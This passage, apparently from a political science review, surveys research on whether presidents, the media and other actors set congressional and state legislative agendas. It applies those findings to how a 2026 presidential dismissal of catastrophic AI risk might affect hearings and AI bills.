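A time series is a sequence of measurements of the same thing at regular intervals, such as the percentage of each month's congressional hearings that deal with health care. If this percentage rises and falls with the percentage of the president's speeches that deal with health care, the correlation alone is little evidence that either influences the other, because an outside event such as a hospital scandal would raise both.

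Last month's hearings help predict this month's, since committees tend to stay with a subject for a while. Researchers test whether adding what the president said last month improves that prediction. If it does, economists say that presidential attention "Granger-causes" hearings, after Clive Granger, who published the test in 1969.

With invented numbers, a simple version of the equation is

hearings this month = constant + 0.5 × hearings last month + 0.2 × presidential attention last month,

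where hearings and attention are both percentage shares. If the president gives the issue 10 percentage points more of his speeches for a single month, its share of hearings rises by 2 points the month after. Half of that carries over to the following month, then half of what is left, and so on. The whole effect adds up to 4 points of one month's hearings.

The researcher also tests the reverse, whether hearings predict what the president talks about. Vector autoregression can run these tests on several series at once. It uses one equation each for the president, Congress and the news media, and each equation includes the recent past of all three. If the president was only repeating the newspapers, newspaper coverage should predict hearings, and the coefficient on his own statements should shrink towards zero.

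Granger causation means only that one series helps to forecast another. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* that committees have to announce a hearing at least a week ahead. A president can therefore learn in late March of a hearing set for April, give a speech on its subject that month, and appear in monthly data to have prompted it. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If a chair changes her hearings because she anticipates the president's position, the changes come before his speeches, and Congress appears to have led.

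### Who follows whom

Edwards and Wood (1999), in *Who Influences Whom?*, tracked presidential, congressional and media attention to crime, education, health care, US–Soviet relations and the Arab–Israeli conflict. They found that most of the time the president reacts, mainly to news coverage and world events. On domestic policy the influence ran in more than one direction, which they thought gave presidents a chance to lead on major initiatives. Scholars had for decades thought of the president as the main agenda setter in Washington, but few had measured the president's influence.

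Clinton's 1993 health care plan, which Larocca also used, is an example. Peake and Eshbaugh-Soha (2008) argue in *The Agenda-Setting Impact of Major Presidential TV Addresses* that Clinton could raise awareness of health care because the news media had not been covering it.

Presidents also have limited influence over how much attention the economy gets, although their political success depends on it. *Presidents and the Economic Agenda* (Eshbaugh-Soha and Peake, 2005) used vector autoregression to test whether presidents' public statements about the economy changed how much attention Congress and the media gave it. The statements had some influence, but presidents were mainly responding to media coverage.

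Rutledge and Larsen Price (2014), in *The President as Agenda Setter-in-Chief*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied defence, the environment, health care, international affairs, crime and the economy from 1956 to 2005. In all six, more attention from the president was associated with more attention from Congress, and they describe Congress as reactive. The effect was largest in international affairs, where Edwards and Wood had found presidents mostly reacting.

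These results are partly compatible. A president may talk about a war only because it has broken out and still be the person who gets Congress to take it up. But part of the disagreement could come from what the studies measured. Edwards and Wood tracked the media as well as Congress and the presidency, while Rutledge and Larsen Price set out to compare Congress with the presidency. If a model leaves out the news, the president's coefficient can include some of the news's effect, so the higher estimates of presidential leadership may be too high.

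It is also unclear which pattern to expect for AI. AI is a domestic issue when Congress debates whether to displace state laws and an international one when Congress debates chip exports to China.

Presidents have to go through the news media to reach voters, and Peake and Eshbaugh-Soha studied that step separately. They checked whether news coverage of the economy, energy, drugs and Central America rose after 40 televised presidential addresses on those subjects from 1969 to 2000. Coverage rose after 14 of the speeches (35%), but the increase lasted beyond the month of the speech after only 4 (10%). George H. W. Bush's 1989 address on drugs, for instance, greatly increased coverage of the issue, but other stories soon displaced it.

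Whether an address raised coverage depended mainly on how much the media had already covered the subject and how worried the public was about it, and to a lesser extent on the president's approval rating. Peake and Eshbaugh-Soha had reasoned that a president could add less to coverage that was already heavy. AI risk was already in the news when Trump posted about it in September 2026, and a few lines on social media are a much smaller event than a televised address. By this reasoning, his posts probably added little to the coverage.

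Fagan (2017), in *Marching Orders?*, examined the platforms that the parties publish before presidential elections, from 1948 to 2014. He treats the winning party's platform as a list of the president's promises, because the candidate's campaign largely writes it. Topics that the platform emphasised took up more of the agenda in the first Congress after the election, but the effect faded after that. When the president's party controlled Congress, these topics were also associated with more hearings on bills.

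This timing matches Larocca's prediction that a president has most influence in his first two years, though Fagan explains it differently. In Fagan's account, new problems come up that the platform didn't cover, and the midterm elections bring in members with their own promises. A party platform that dismissed or omitted AI risk might therefore matter for about two years, unless the president kept returning to the subject.

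### The State of the Union and presidential approval

The State of the Union address is convenient for this kind of research because it comes at about the same time each year and covers many subjects. In *Popular Presidents Can Affect Congressional Attention, for a Little While*, Lovett, Bevan and Baumgartner (2015) compared the space that each address gave to a topic with the change in committee hearings on that topic afterwards. Their data run from 1953 to 2007 and cover 19 topics from the Policy Agendas Project, a database that classifies government activity by subject.

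*Popular presidents can influence Congress with the State of the Union* (2014), a summary they wrote for a London School of Economics blog, describes the study's design. For each topic and year, the models relate the percentage of the address that the president spent on the topic to the proportional change in the number of hearings, controlling for media coverage and public opinion.

Lovett and colleagues fitted separate models for the House and the Senate, and for unified and divided government. They also looked separately at February to April, May to December and the whole year. This makes twelve models, and in each of them the effect of the speech can vary with the president's approval rating. The results for the two parts of the year were as follows:

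| Chamber and party control | February to April | May to December |
|---|---|---|
| House, unified government | More hearings if the president is popular | The effect continues |
| House, divided government | More hearings if the president is popular | The effect fades |
| Senate, unified government | More hearings from about 60% approval | No effect |
| Senate, divided government | More hearings only at the very highest approval | No effect |

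An unpopular president's address had no detectable effect in either chamber, whichever party controlled it. Approval mattered more than party, since a popular president could influence House committees even when the other party ran them. Lovett and colleagues think members of both parties want voters to see them dealing with a popular president's issues. When they wrote their summary, Barack Obama's approval was around 40%, and they expected committees to ignore his next address.

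The study found that addresses predict hearings only when the president is popular, which makes it better evidence of influence than a plain correlation between speeches and hearings would be. A plain correlation could arise because the White House knows a good deal about what Congress is about to do. Many laws expire on a known date, for example, so a president could fill his address with subjects that committees were going to take up anyway. But unpopular presidents know those dates too, so if this were the explanation, their addresses should also predict hearings.

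However, a shock such as the attacks of September 2001 can raise approval and may also turn both the president and Congress to the same subject. The controls for media coverage and public opinion should remove some of this problem, but probably not all of it. The result for the Senate under divided government is the most suspect because it appears only at the highest approval ratings, which are rare and may often follow a crisis.

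If the effect is real, its pattern fits some of the proposed mechanisms better than others. Voters' priorities would explain why the president's approval rating matters so much and why committees run by the other party respond. Scarce attention would explain why the effect usually fades by May. Party loyalty can explain why a House run by the president's party keeps to his topics all year, but it can't easily explain why his party ignores him when he is unpopular. Fear of a veto shouldn't depend much on approval, and a study of which topics get hearings would be a poor way to detect it.

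### News coverage as a rival cause

Walgrave and colleagues estimated how congressional hearings respond to the news, without including the president in their model. They tracked 16 domestic topics month by month from 1996 to 2006, using 31,034 front-page stories in the *New York Times* and 15,435 hearings. When a topic's share of the front page over the previous three months was one percentage point higher, its share of hearings was 0.44 points higher on average.

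They expected coverage to have more effect during a "media storm". They defined a storm as starting when coverage of a topic rises by at least 150% from the previous week. It must also fill at least a fifth of the front page and last at least a week. There were 61 storms about events in the United States during the period, including the Columbine school shooting and Hurricane Katrina.

In the model that accounts for media storms, each additional percentage point of coverage on a topic was associated with a 0.26-point increase in its share of hearings when there had been no recent storm. The increase was 0.39 points if one of the last three months had a storm and 0.53 points if two did. Walgrave and colleagues conclude that Congress underreacts to ordinary coverage and overreacts once coverage passes a threshold.

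Although the slope is steeper during storms, as Walgrave and colleagues say, a brief storm doesn't necessarily bring more hearings than a steady run of stories. In the same model, each month with a storm also lowers the predicted share of hearings by 2.4 points before the steeper slope is taken into account. Together, the two figures imply that a storm is associated with more hearings than the same amount of steady coverage only if the topic has filled more than about 18% of the front page over three months. The average topic filled about 3%.

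The effects are also modest in absolute terms. A topic that rose from 3% to 13% of the front page without a media storm would gain 2.6 percentage points in its share of hearings, or about three more hearings in an average month, when Congress held about 117. All the model's variables together explain only about 5% of the monthly variation within a topic, so other factors must account for most of a committee's calendar.

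Walgrave and colleagues ran the Granger test in both directions and found that media coverage and hearings each predict the other. The test statistic was larger for coverage predicting hearings (5.98 against 3.87), which they take as a sign that the media have the stronger influence. But a larger test statistic means stronger evidence of an effect, not necessarily a larger effect. Each result also establishes the relationship for at least one of the 16 topics, not necessarily all of them.

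Public opinion about the country's most important problem in one month did not predict hearings in the next. This is compatible with Carpenter's conclusion that the priorities of Congress and the public match well over time, because two series can move together over decades without doing so from month to month.

None of this rules out an effect of presidents, since some of the front-page stories were presumably about things a president had said. Walgrave and colleagues treat coverage as one way politicians learn about events, and don't claim that it has an effect of its own. Still, coverage is a serious rival explanation for anything that follows a presidential statement, because presidents tend to speak about subjects already in the news.

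The September 2026 row over slowing AI development is an example. If it filled front pages for long enough, Congress would probably have held more hearings on AI even if Trump had said nothing. To tell whether his posts led to more hearings or fewer, researchers would need to estimate how many the coverage alone would have produced. A committee that held two hearings after the row might look active, but if the coverage would normally have led to five, the president may have prevented three.

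### Whether presidents divide the parties

Getting an issue onto the agenda may make it harder to pass a law on it. *Dividers, Not Uniters* (Lee 2008) studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that the two parties were systematically further apart on items from the president's agenda.

The gap could arise because presidents choose divisive issues. A president who campaigns on taxes, for example, will preside over partisan votes on taxes without having caused the division. Lee still found the gap after controlling for the content of the issue and other factors that affect partisanship, and when analysing votes on ideologically divisive issues separately.

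Lee's explanation, which is close to the party mechanism described earlier, is that the president's party tends to benefit politically when he succeeds, while the other party gains little and may lose.

If the finding carries over to AI, a president who champions a frontier safety bill might lose it votes. Thune was working with a Democrat on his bill, and Obernolte was working with one on the FRONTIER Act. Such bills need support from both parties. Trump's endorsement could win over reluctant Republicans but make Democrats less willing to give him a success. The net effect on votes would depend on which group was larger and on whether Democrats wanted the law enough to let him take credit for it.

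The effect of a president dismissing an issue is less clear. Lee's reasoning implies that this would divide the parties only if he turned his dismissal into something he could succeed or fail at. Trump arguably did so by asking Congress for preemption, but members of both parties resisted it in late 2025, so his involvement didn't produce a clean party split in that case.

A president's public appeals may also lose him votes. Wilson Quarterly's *Not So Bully* reports on a study that found electorally vulnerable senators were slightly more likely to support a president after he spoke on national television, especially if they belonged to his party, while House members were slightly more likely to oppose him. The researchers suspected that presidents make these appeals when support for a bill is already falling, so the speeches may have followed the loss of House support rather than caused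 it. The appeals did improve a bill's chances of reaching a vote, which is the more relevant result for legislative agendas.

Members of Congress also refer to the president in their own arguments. Noble (2023), in *Presidential Cues and the Nationalization of Congressional Rhetoric, 1973-2016*, searched nearly two million floor speeches for the sitting president's surname or the words "the president". He compared each member's speeches under a president of their own party with their speeches under a president of the other party, so a member's combative personality can't explain the difference between the two sets of speeches.

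The average House member mentioned the president in 17.2 speeches in each two-year Congress, and the average senator in 73.8. Belonging to the party opposing the president added 3.9 speeches (23%) in the House and 15.9 (22%) in the Senate. The gap between the parties was small in the 1980s but grew substantially from Clinton's presidency onwards.

Ted Cruz and John Thune, who now have a large say over AI bills, were among the senators who mentioned President Obama most often in the Congress of 2013–14. Cruz mentioned him in 60% of his Senate speeches and Thune in 44%.

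Noble thinks that opposition members mention the president to make a policy look partisan and to win approval from their own voters. In his survey experiment, Republican respondents approved more of a Republican senator who mentioned Joe Biden, and became less keen on compromise. Opposition members of the House mention the president less often in districts where he won a larger share of the vote.

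This suggests that a statement downplaying AI risk could change how Congress talks about the risk even if it changes nobody's opinion of it. Democrats can easily quote the word "HOAX". Once they routinely attach Trump's name to the subject, a Republican who wants a safety law has to side with them against her own president, which she didn't have to do when AI risk was a technical matter.

Trump may be an exception to Noble's rule, though. Noble also studied members' email newsletters to constituents and found that Republicans mentioned Trump more often than Democrats did for most of his first term. The usual pattern returned in Biden's first two years. Noble suggests that Trump's emphasis on personal allegiance could explain the exception. If so, congressional Republicans may feel more pressure to repeat what Trump says about AI than members of earlier presidents' parties would have.

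Fu (2024) analysed the text of members' responses to the State of the Union and also found that Republicans and Democrats differ, both in content and in how they engage with the president's own terms. But neither Fu nor Noble establishes that members who talk about the president's subjects go on to hold hearings or write bills. Noble counted any speech that mentions the president, whatever its topic, and a member can mention him to avoid discussing the topic.

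### State legislators

States make much of the law on AI, so it matters whether presidents influence state legislators too. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, describes a study of more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021. The researchers trained a classifier to identify each tweet's topic, then tested whether state lawmakers' attention followed that of constituents, local and national media, members of Congress or the president.

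State lawmakers responded to the public in their own state, most of all to partisans who follow state politics closely. They also responded to members of Congress and, to a lesser extent, state media. Trump in 2018, Biden in 2021, and national outlets such as CNN and Fox News had no substantial effect on which issues state lawmakers discussed.

This evidence suggests that a president's dismissal of AI risk would do little by itself to stop state legislators from taking an interest in it. He could still influence them indirectly if he changes what members of Congress talk about and state lawmakers follow Congress. The study also measured what lawmakers tweet about, which can differ from what legislatures act on, since a legislator can keep tweeting about a bill that her leaders don't intend to pass.

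A null result of this kind rules out little. For example, the White House sent its letter against Utah's HB 286 to one majority leader. If the letter worked, it did so without changing what most Utah legislators thought was important, so a count of topics across millions of tweets would not detect its effect.

### Applying the results to AI risk

The attention studies measured how much presidents talked about a subject, not what they said about it. If Trump spent 5% of a State of the Union address calling AI risk a hoax, the method of Lovett and colleagues would count it the same as 5% spent warning of disaster. For a popular president, the model would then predict more hearings. That prediction may be correct, since a loud denial can draw attention to its subject, but these studies don't separately estimate the effect of reassurance.

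A president's silence about AI is a poor proxy for playing it down. The model predicts fewer hearings on a topic when its share of the address falls than when that share stays the same. But silence, unlike a dismissal, gives a committee chair no new reason to expect a veto.

Hearings that never happen are also hard to detect statistically. In the data that Walgrave and colleagues used, Congress held about 1,400 hearings a year. Suppose committees would have held four on catastrophic AI risk, but hold none after a statement from the president. The president has kept the subject off the agenda completely, yet the annual total has fallen by only 0.3%, far too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

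The topic categories also make attention to AI hard to track. The twenty major topics that Fagan lists from the Policy Agendas Project include science and technology, defence, and trade, but not AI. In the data that Walgrave and colleagues used, each hearing has a single main topic, so a hearing on frontier developers might go under science and technology and one on chip exports under trade. If a president persuaded Congress to treat AI mainly as a contest with China, the data might show less attention to science and more to trade, but would not show that AI was involved. Walgrave and colleagues leave trade and defence out of their analysis.

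Counting AI hearings separately would help, but it would not show which AI issues Congress was addressing. Suppose committees hold 20 hearings on AI in one year, 8 of them on catastrophic risk. The president then dismisses that risk, and the next year committees hold 30, 2 of them on catastrophic risk. A researcher who used only the total would report that Congress was paying more attention to AI, and might conclude that the dismissal had backfired, even though hearings on catastrophic risk had fallen by three quarters. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to read the hearings, or classify them with software, and separate those on catastrophic risk from those on competitiveness, jobs or electricity.

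Lee's evidence on party division is similarly incomplete. It comes from votes, so it excludes bills that leaders keep off the floor or that sponsors abandon.

The data are also getting old, ending in 2007 for Lovett and colleagues and in 2004 for Lee. Noble's figures suggest that members of Congress have since become more inclined to define themselves by their support for or opposition to the president. The finding that a popular president can influence committees run by the other party may therefore hold less strongly now. A president's own party could also have become more responsive to him, even when he is unpopular with everyone else.

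If the older pattern still holds, Trump's State of the Union addresses in 2027 and 2028 should have little influence on committees. Democrats will control both chambers, and under divided government a president needed high approval to influence the House and exceptionally high approval to influence the Senate. Whether a speech called for attention to AI risk or dismissed it, it would have little effect on the hearing schedule. Committee chairs would still have to consider his veto when deciding what to put in a bill.

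## Experiments and surveys with lawmakers and voters

Counts of speeches and hearings can't fully rule out the possibility that an outside event influenced both the president and Congress. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing which legislators receive a message. If those who received it then behave differently from those who didn't, by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. Political scientists have run such experiments in American state legislatures, including one about AI, with messages from a think tank and from a legislative caucus. A president has powers and party ties that a think tank lacks, so the results apply only partly to executive statements.

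### Emails about AI to state legislators

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email. Some offices received a story, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Half of the versions emphasised technological competition and half emphasised ethics. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December.

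An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

These are relative increases, which are easy to misread without the base rate, the share of control offices that engaged. Neither the paper's abstract nor Schiff and Schiff's summary for a London School of Economics blog gives that share. If 5% of control offices engaged, a 34% increase brings the share to 6.7%, which is fewer than two extra offices per hundred emailed. If 20% engaged, it brings the share to about 27%, or about seven extra offices per hundred.

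Legislators in both parties engaged as much with emails that emphasized ethics as with emails that emphasized competition. So at least in 2021, mentioning competition with China, which officials who play down AI risk often say matters more, won no more attention than mentioning harm. But the harms in these emails were things like a wrongful arrest. Legislators might respond quite differently to a warning of mass casualties, either because it is more alarming or because they find it harder to believe.

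Offices in states with little experience of AI legislation engaged more, which fits the idea that information matters most to people who have little of it. The emails went out about a year before ChatGPT's release. Legislators have heard much more about AI since then, so the same emails might now have less effect.

A click is also weak evidence that a lawmaker will hold a hearing or introduce a bill, because it takes only a few seconds and the person clicking may be an aide.

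### Briefings that changed what legislators sponsored

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, measured whether legislators publicly supported a bill by cosponsoring it, which is closer to the legislative agenda. He worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans caucus of a Southern state legislature and briefed legislators one to one. He describes the design in an interview with Grossmann (2022), *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, met about 75 legislators, and randomly picked four of the bills for each of them. Each legislator got a one-page research report and about 15 minutes of discussion. Random selection let him compare support for bills a legislator had discussed with him and bills the legislator hadn't.

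Briefings raised cosponsorship 60% above the base rate. Zelizer told Grossmann that talking to 20 legislators persuaded one to cosponsor one of the bills. If he meant 20 briefings on a single bill, the two figures imply that cosponsorship rose from about 8% to about 13%. If he meant 20 meetings covering four bills each, they imply a rise from about 2% to just over 3%. He calls the effect relatively modest. The percentage increase was about twice that from the think tank's emails, but the two aren't directly comparable because cosponsoring a bill is a much bigger step than clicking a link.

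Most of Zelizer's briefings were favorable to the bill, but one criticized a bill that had a drafting flaw. Legislators who heard it were less likely to cosponsor the bill and less likely to vote for it. This briefing is the closest thing in these experiments to a statement downplaying AI risk, because it gave legislators a reason not to act. It covered only one bill, though, and legislators could check the technical defect themselves by reading the bill, which they could not do with a claim that catastrophic AI risk is a hoax.

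The briefings also widened the divide between legislators, because those already inclined to support a bill became more likely to do so while the others weren't convinced. The effects were largest when the legislator was similar to the source of the information, as the theory of biased messengers predicts. A president's statement on AI might likewise be most persuasive to members of his own party.

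When Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016, he also looked at legislators who shared an office suite with someone he had briefed. Their support for the bills rose about 60% as much as that of the legislators he briefed.

Christian Fong, whom Grossmann also interviewed, found something similar in Congress. He studied members who joined a committee mid-session, when little else in Congress was changing. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new committee member's bills voted with that member about four more times over the session than before. These pairs already voted together 73% of the time, so Fong thinks four extra votes removed a good part of their remaining disagreement. A president might therefore influence many members on a technical subject such as frontier AI by persuading a few whom others consider experts.

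Veterans' bills are popular and fairly nonpartisan, and Zelizer warns against assuming that colleagues have this much influence on contested issues, about which legislators know more. Information can also win a bill more sponsors without getting it passed. Even among these bills, one that would have extended scholarships for students in military training failed because it cost money.

### What legislators thought before the parties took sides

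In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) provide a record of state legislators' opinions on AI from before party cues arrived, which makes the effect of those cues easier to see. They invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states responded by early 2022, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans were overrepresented, at 65% of the sample compared with 54% of all state legislators, and respondents were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

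| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

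Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so each Democratic figure could easily be off by 15 points. The gaps of 5 to 9 points could be due to chance, but the gaps of around 30 points very probably aren't. Legislators of both parties worried about AI in general, and 65% of all respondents wanted to start regulating immediately. They divided on questions that involved existing party disagreements, such as policing or the size of government.

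Legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. Democrats ranked the federal government higher, though the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.06). This is the only result in the survey that bears on how far legislators listen to the executive. It is ambiguous because Joe Biden was president at the time, so Democrats may have been expressing trust in federal agencies or in their own party's administration. Asking legislators the same question under Trump would help distinguish the two.

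Jacobson and colleagues combined the survey with case studies of four AI measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. They identified four "triggers" that can turn a new issue partisan.

How legislators define a problem can affect whether a bill wins support across parties. Idaho's HB 118 of 2019 dealt with software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Its supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that no such bias existed. The sponsor, a Republican, then dropped the requirement that companies show their tools to be free of bias, and argued instead that the public should be able to see how the tools worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

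The choice of policy tool can have the same effect. In 2019 the Illinois legislature passed a bill, with support from both parties, requiring employers to tell applicants if AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report the race of applicants and hires to the state. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but they objected to the burden on business.

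A third trigger is who takes part in the debate. In 2021, Colorado considered a bill on insurers' use of AI. Ten insurance associations opposed it, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a Colorado bill to limit facial recognition, and only two witnesses spoke against it. That bill won some Republican votes.

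The last trigger is the policy area an issue becomes attached to, since each area has its own established interests and long-running conflicts. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, and Jacobson and colleagues think this helped keep it out of the usual partisan dispute over crime. They use the term "subsystem shopping" for the tactic of choosing the policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance.

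A president could activate any of the four triggers, although none of them is itself a statement by an executive. A president who describes safety rules for frontier developers as government control of business ties those rules to a dispute the parties have had for decades. Legislators could then take their usual sides without forming a view on AI.

Without such a cue, catastrophic risk ought to be one of the less partisan AI subjects. Jacobson and colleagues found that legislators of both parties could work together when the technology seemed to create a new problem, but had more trouble when it seemed to worsen an old, divisive one. Loss of human control over an AI system is a new problem. A duty to publish safety plans, like the one in Utah's HB 286, is also closer to the disclosure rules that Republicans accepted in Idaho and Illinois than to a licensing scheme.

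This inference calls for caution. The early agreement may have been shallow, as Jacobson and colleagues suspect it often was. Republicans might have backed light rules to head off stricter ones, and Democrats might have backed them as a first step. The case studies also include only bills that became law, so they leave out any that party conflict or a governor's opposition blocked, which would be the most useful cases for studying executive influence.

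### Whether voters follow their leaders

Legislators also care what their voters will think. If Republican voters adopt Trump's view of AI risk, a Republican legislator who acts against it gains little and may draw a primary challenger. If they don't, she is freer to disagree with him.

Surveys usually can't show whether voters follow a leader or merely agree with him, because leaders mostly take positions that suit their party's ideology. Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology*, avoided this problem by choosing issues on which Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements, so they could truthfully attribute either position to him. They told some respondents that Trump had taken the liberal position on a policy, told others that he had taken the conservative one, and showed a control group the policy without his name.

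*Does Political Party Trump Ideology*, a BYU News article from the researchers' university, reports that many respondents moved towards whichever position they had been told was Trump's. The people most likely to follow him in either direction were those who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and self-described conservatives, who followed him even to liberal positions. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty moves opinion more than ideological principle does.

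There is some reason to expect the same with AI. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI hasn't become a strongly polarising issue. Respondents knew little about AI and automation, and many were pessimistic about the effects on jobs. If people who know little about politics are the most willing to follow a leader, people who know little about AI may be more willing to follow one on AI. But a voter can know nothing about frontier models and still have firm political views or a strong fear of losing her job.

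Voters seem to have their own preferences about AI rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair of invented proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

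In a forced choice between two options, people picked safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preference for safety was about four times as large as the preferences on the other two questions. It was among the strongest in the United States, where respondents also preferred government to company authority. Respondents' left-right political position made no difference.

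These results give legislators grounds to doubt that voters want the deregulation a president is offering. However, the proposals had no party labels or leaders' names. People who prefer safety might change their minds once they learn where their party or its leader stands, as Barber and Pope's respondents did on other issues. The experiment also asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so many respondents may have taken "safety" to mean fewer wrongful arrests rather than preventing a catastrophe.

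Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who thought AI was risky had a stronger preference for safety. If perceiving risk causes people to want safety rules, a president who convinced voters that the danger is small could weaken support for those rules without mentioning regulation. But the researchers varied the proposals and not the respondents' sense of risk, so the experiment does not show whether changing people's sense of risk would change their preference for safety.

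Some polling suggests that Republican voters haven't simply adopted Trump's position on AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* describes a survey in which Trump voters in Republican states were more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. However, the institute takes a side in this debate, and answers about hypothetical candidates are a poor guide to how people vote. It is also unclear how many of these voters knew what Trump had said about AI. If many didn't, his influence over them could grow as more coverage makes his position better known.

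Other surveys have found gaps between the parties. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey of Germans and Americans, supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to want all four kinds of AI moderation it covered, including measures for safety and against bias. This matches what those parties' leaders say, so the researchers considered it consistent with people following party cues. It is equally consistent with people choosing a party that already shares their views. Women were also more likely than men to want these measures, which suggests that such gaps can arise without cues from party leaders.

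Changes in opinion over time are somewhat better evidence. The Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations found that Republicans and Democrats had about the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Republicans had become more favourable and Democrats much less so (Washington Times, 2026). Trump returned to office between the two polls and promoted the industry, so both groups may have been reacting to him. But Democrats may have been reacting to the companies themselves or to fears about jobs. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March 2026 found that 50% of employed Democrats were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. It is hard to say whether the distrust or the job fears came first, since people who distrust an industry may also expect worse from it.

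Opinions of AI companies are different from opinions about catastrophic risk. For example, a Republican can admire the companies and still want them to test their models for dangerous abilities.

### An experiment with a message from the executive

Nobody seems to have published an experiment yet that randomly attributes a position on catastrophic AI risk to a named president or minister. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* comes close in one respect, because it reports how far American voters agreed with quotations from prominent people, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, the investor Marc Andreessen, Senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV. Agreement was highest for the Pope, at 60%, followed by Hawley at 44%, and lowest for Andreessen.

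These numbers can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the wording. The Pope asks people who build AI to "cultivate moral discernment", and many would agree with that no matter who wrote it. Hawley accuses AI of working against "the working man", which is a much stronger claim.

To isolate the speaker's effect, researchers would have to keep the words the same. They could show every respondent a short description of a bill that makes frontier developers publish safety plans. Some would read only the description, while others would also read an argument that the danger is exaggerated and existing law is enough, presented without a name, as Trump's view, or as a technology executive's view. If support for the bill were lower among people who read the argument as Trump's than among people who read it without a name, his name would be the cause. The argument itself would be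 the cause if support were equally lower in both groups than among people who read only the description.

If half of Republicans supported the bill to begin with, such a study would need nearly 1,600 Republicans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change.

Testing both a warning and a reassurance is harder without deceiving people, because the same leader must have said both. In September 2026, Vance conceded that AI carries risks but also likened the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse. Researchers could, for example, truthfully show one group the first remark and another group the second.

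The most useful addition to experiments with legislators would be questions about why they reacted as they did. After reading the statement, legislators could estimate how large the risk is, how likely the president is to sign a bill, and whether their own leaders would allow a vote. A legislator persuaded by the statement would lower her estimate of the risk, while one who now expects a veto would lower her estimate of the chance of a signature but not of the risk.

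Few legislators answer surveys. Jacobson and colleagues wrote to every state legislator in the country and got 129 replies. An experiment that split a sample of that size into two groups would detect only effects of more than 20 percentage points.

Researchers can avoid depending on replies by measuring what legislators do, but sample size is still a problem. Suppose 5% of offices would normally ask for a briefing on the bill, and a presidential statement raised that to about 6.7%. Researchers would need about 3,100 offices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The country has more than 7,300 offices, which is enough for two groups but not for a third that receives the same argument without the president's name.

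Governors often write to legislators about bills, and one could make a better experiment possible by sending such a letter to a randomly chosen half of them a week before the rest. Researchers would compare how many in each half cosponsored the bill during that week. The message would be real and would come from someone with a veto. Zelizer's results suggest that legislators who got the letter would talk to colleagues who hadn't, which would make the measured effect too small. Sending the early letter to all or none of the legislators who share an office would reduce this problem. Legislators who already know a governor's view would react less, so a new governor's first statement on AI would be the best one to test.

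Even a well-run experiment would mainly measure how ordinary members react, while chairs and party leaders decide which bills move. An executive who wants to stop a bill may need to convince just one chair. Most states have two chambers, so only about a hundred people nationwide chair the committee that handles AI bills in their chamber. In a study of chairs alone, with 50 in each group, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more.

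## Text analysis of how legislatures discuss AI

Few legislators answer surveys, but nearly all talk in public, so researchers who study their speeches, posts and hearings can cover whole legislatures and go back several years. Three studies have done this for AI, and a fourth looks at who writes about AI in newspapers. None of the four tests how legislators respond to an executive's statements on catastrophic risk, but they offer ways to measure such a response and some idea of what legislators would have said without those statements.

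### What researchers count

The simplest measure is how often legislators mention AI. Mentions in the congressional record more than tripled between the Congress of 2017–18 and the next one, according to the *2021 AI Index Report* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

Hearings take more effort to arrange, so they are better evidence of a committee's priorities. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that the number of AI-related witnesses at congressional hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. It also reports that industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% to 37%. Thirteen per cent of five witnesses is less than one person, so the 13% figure must come from a different year or from several years combined.

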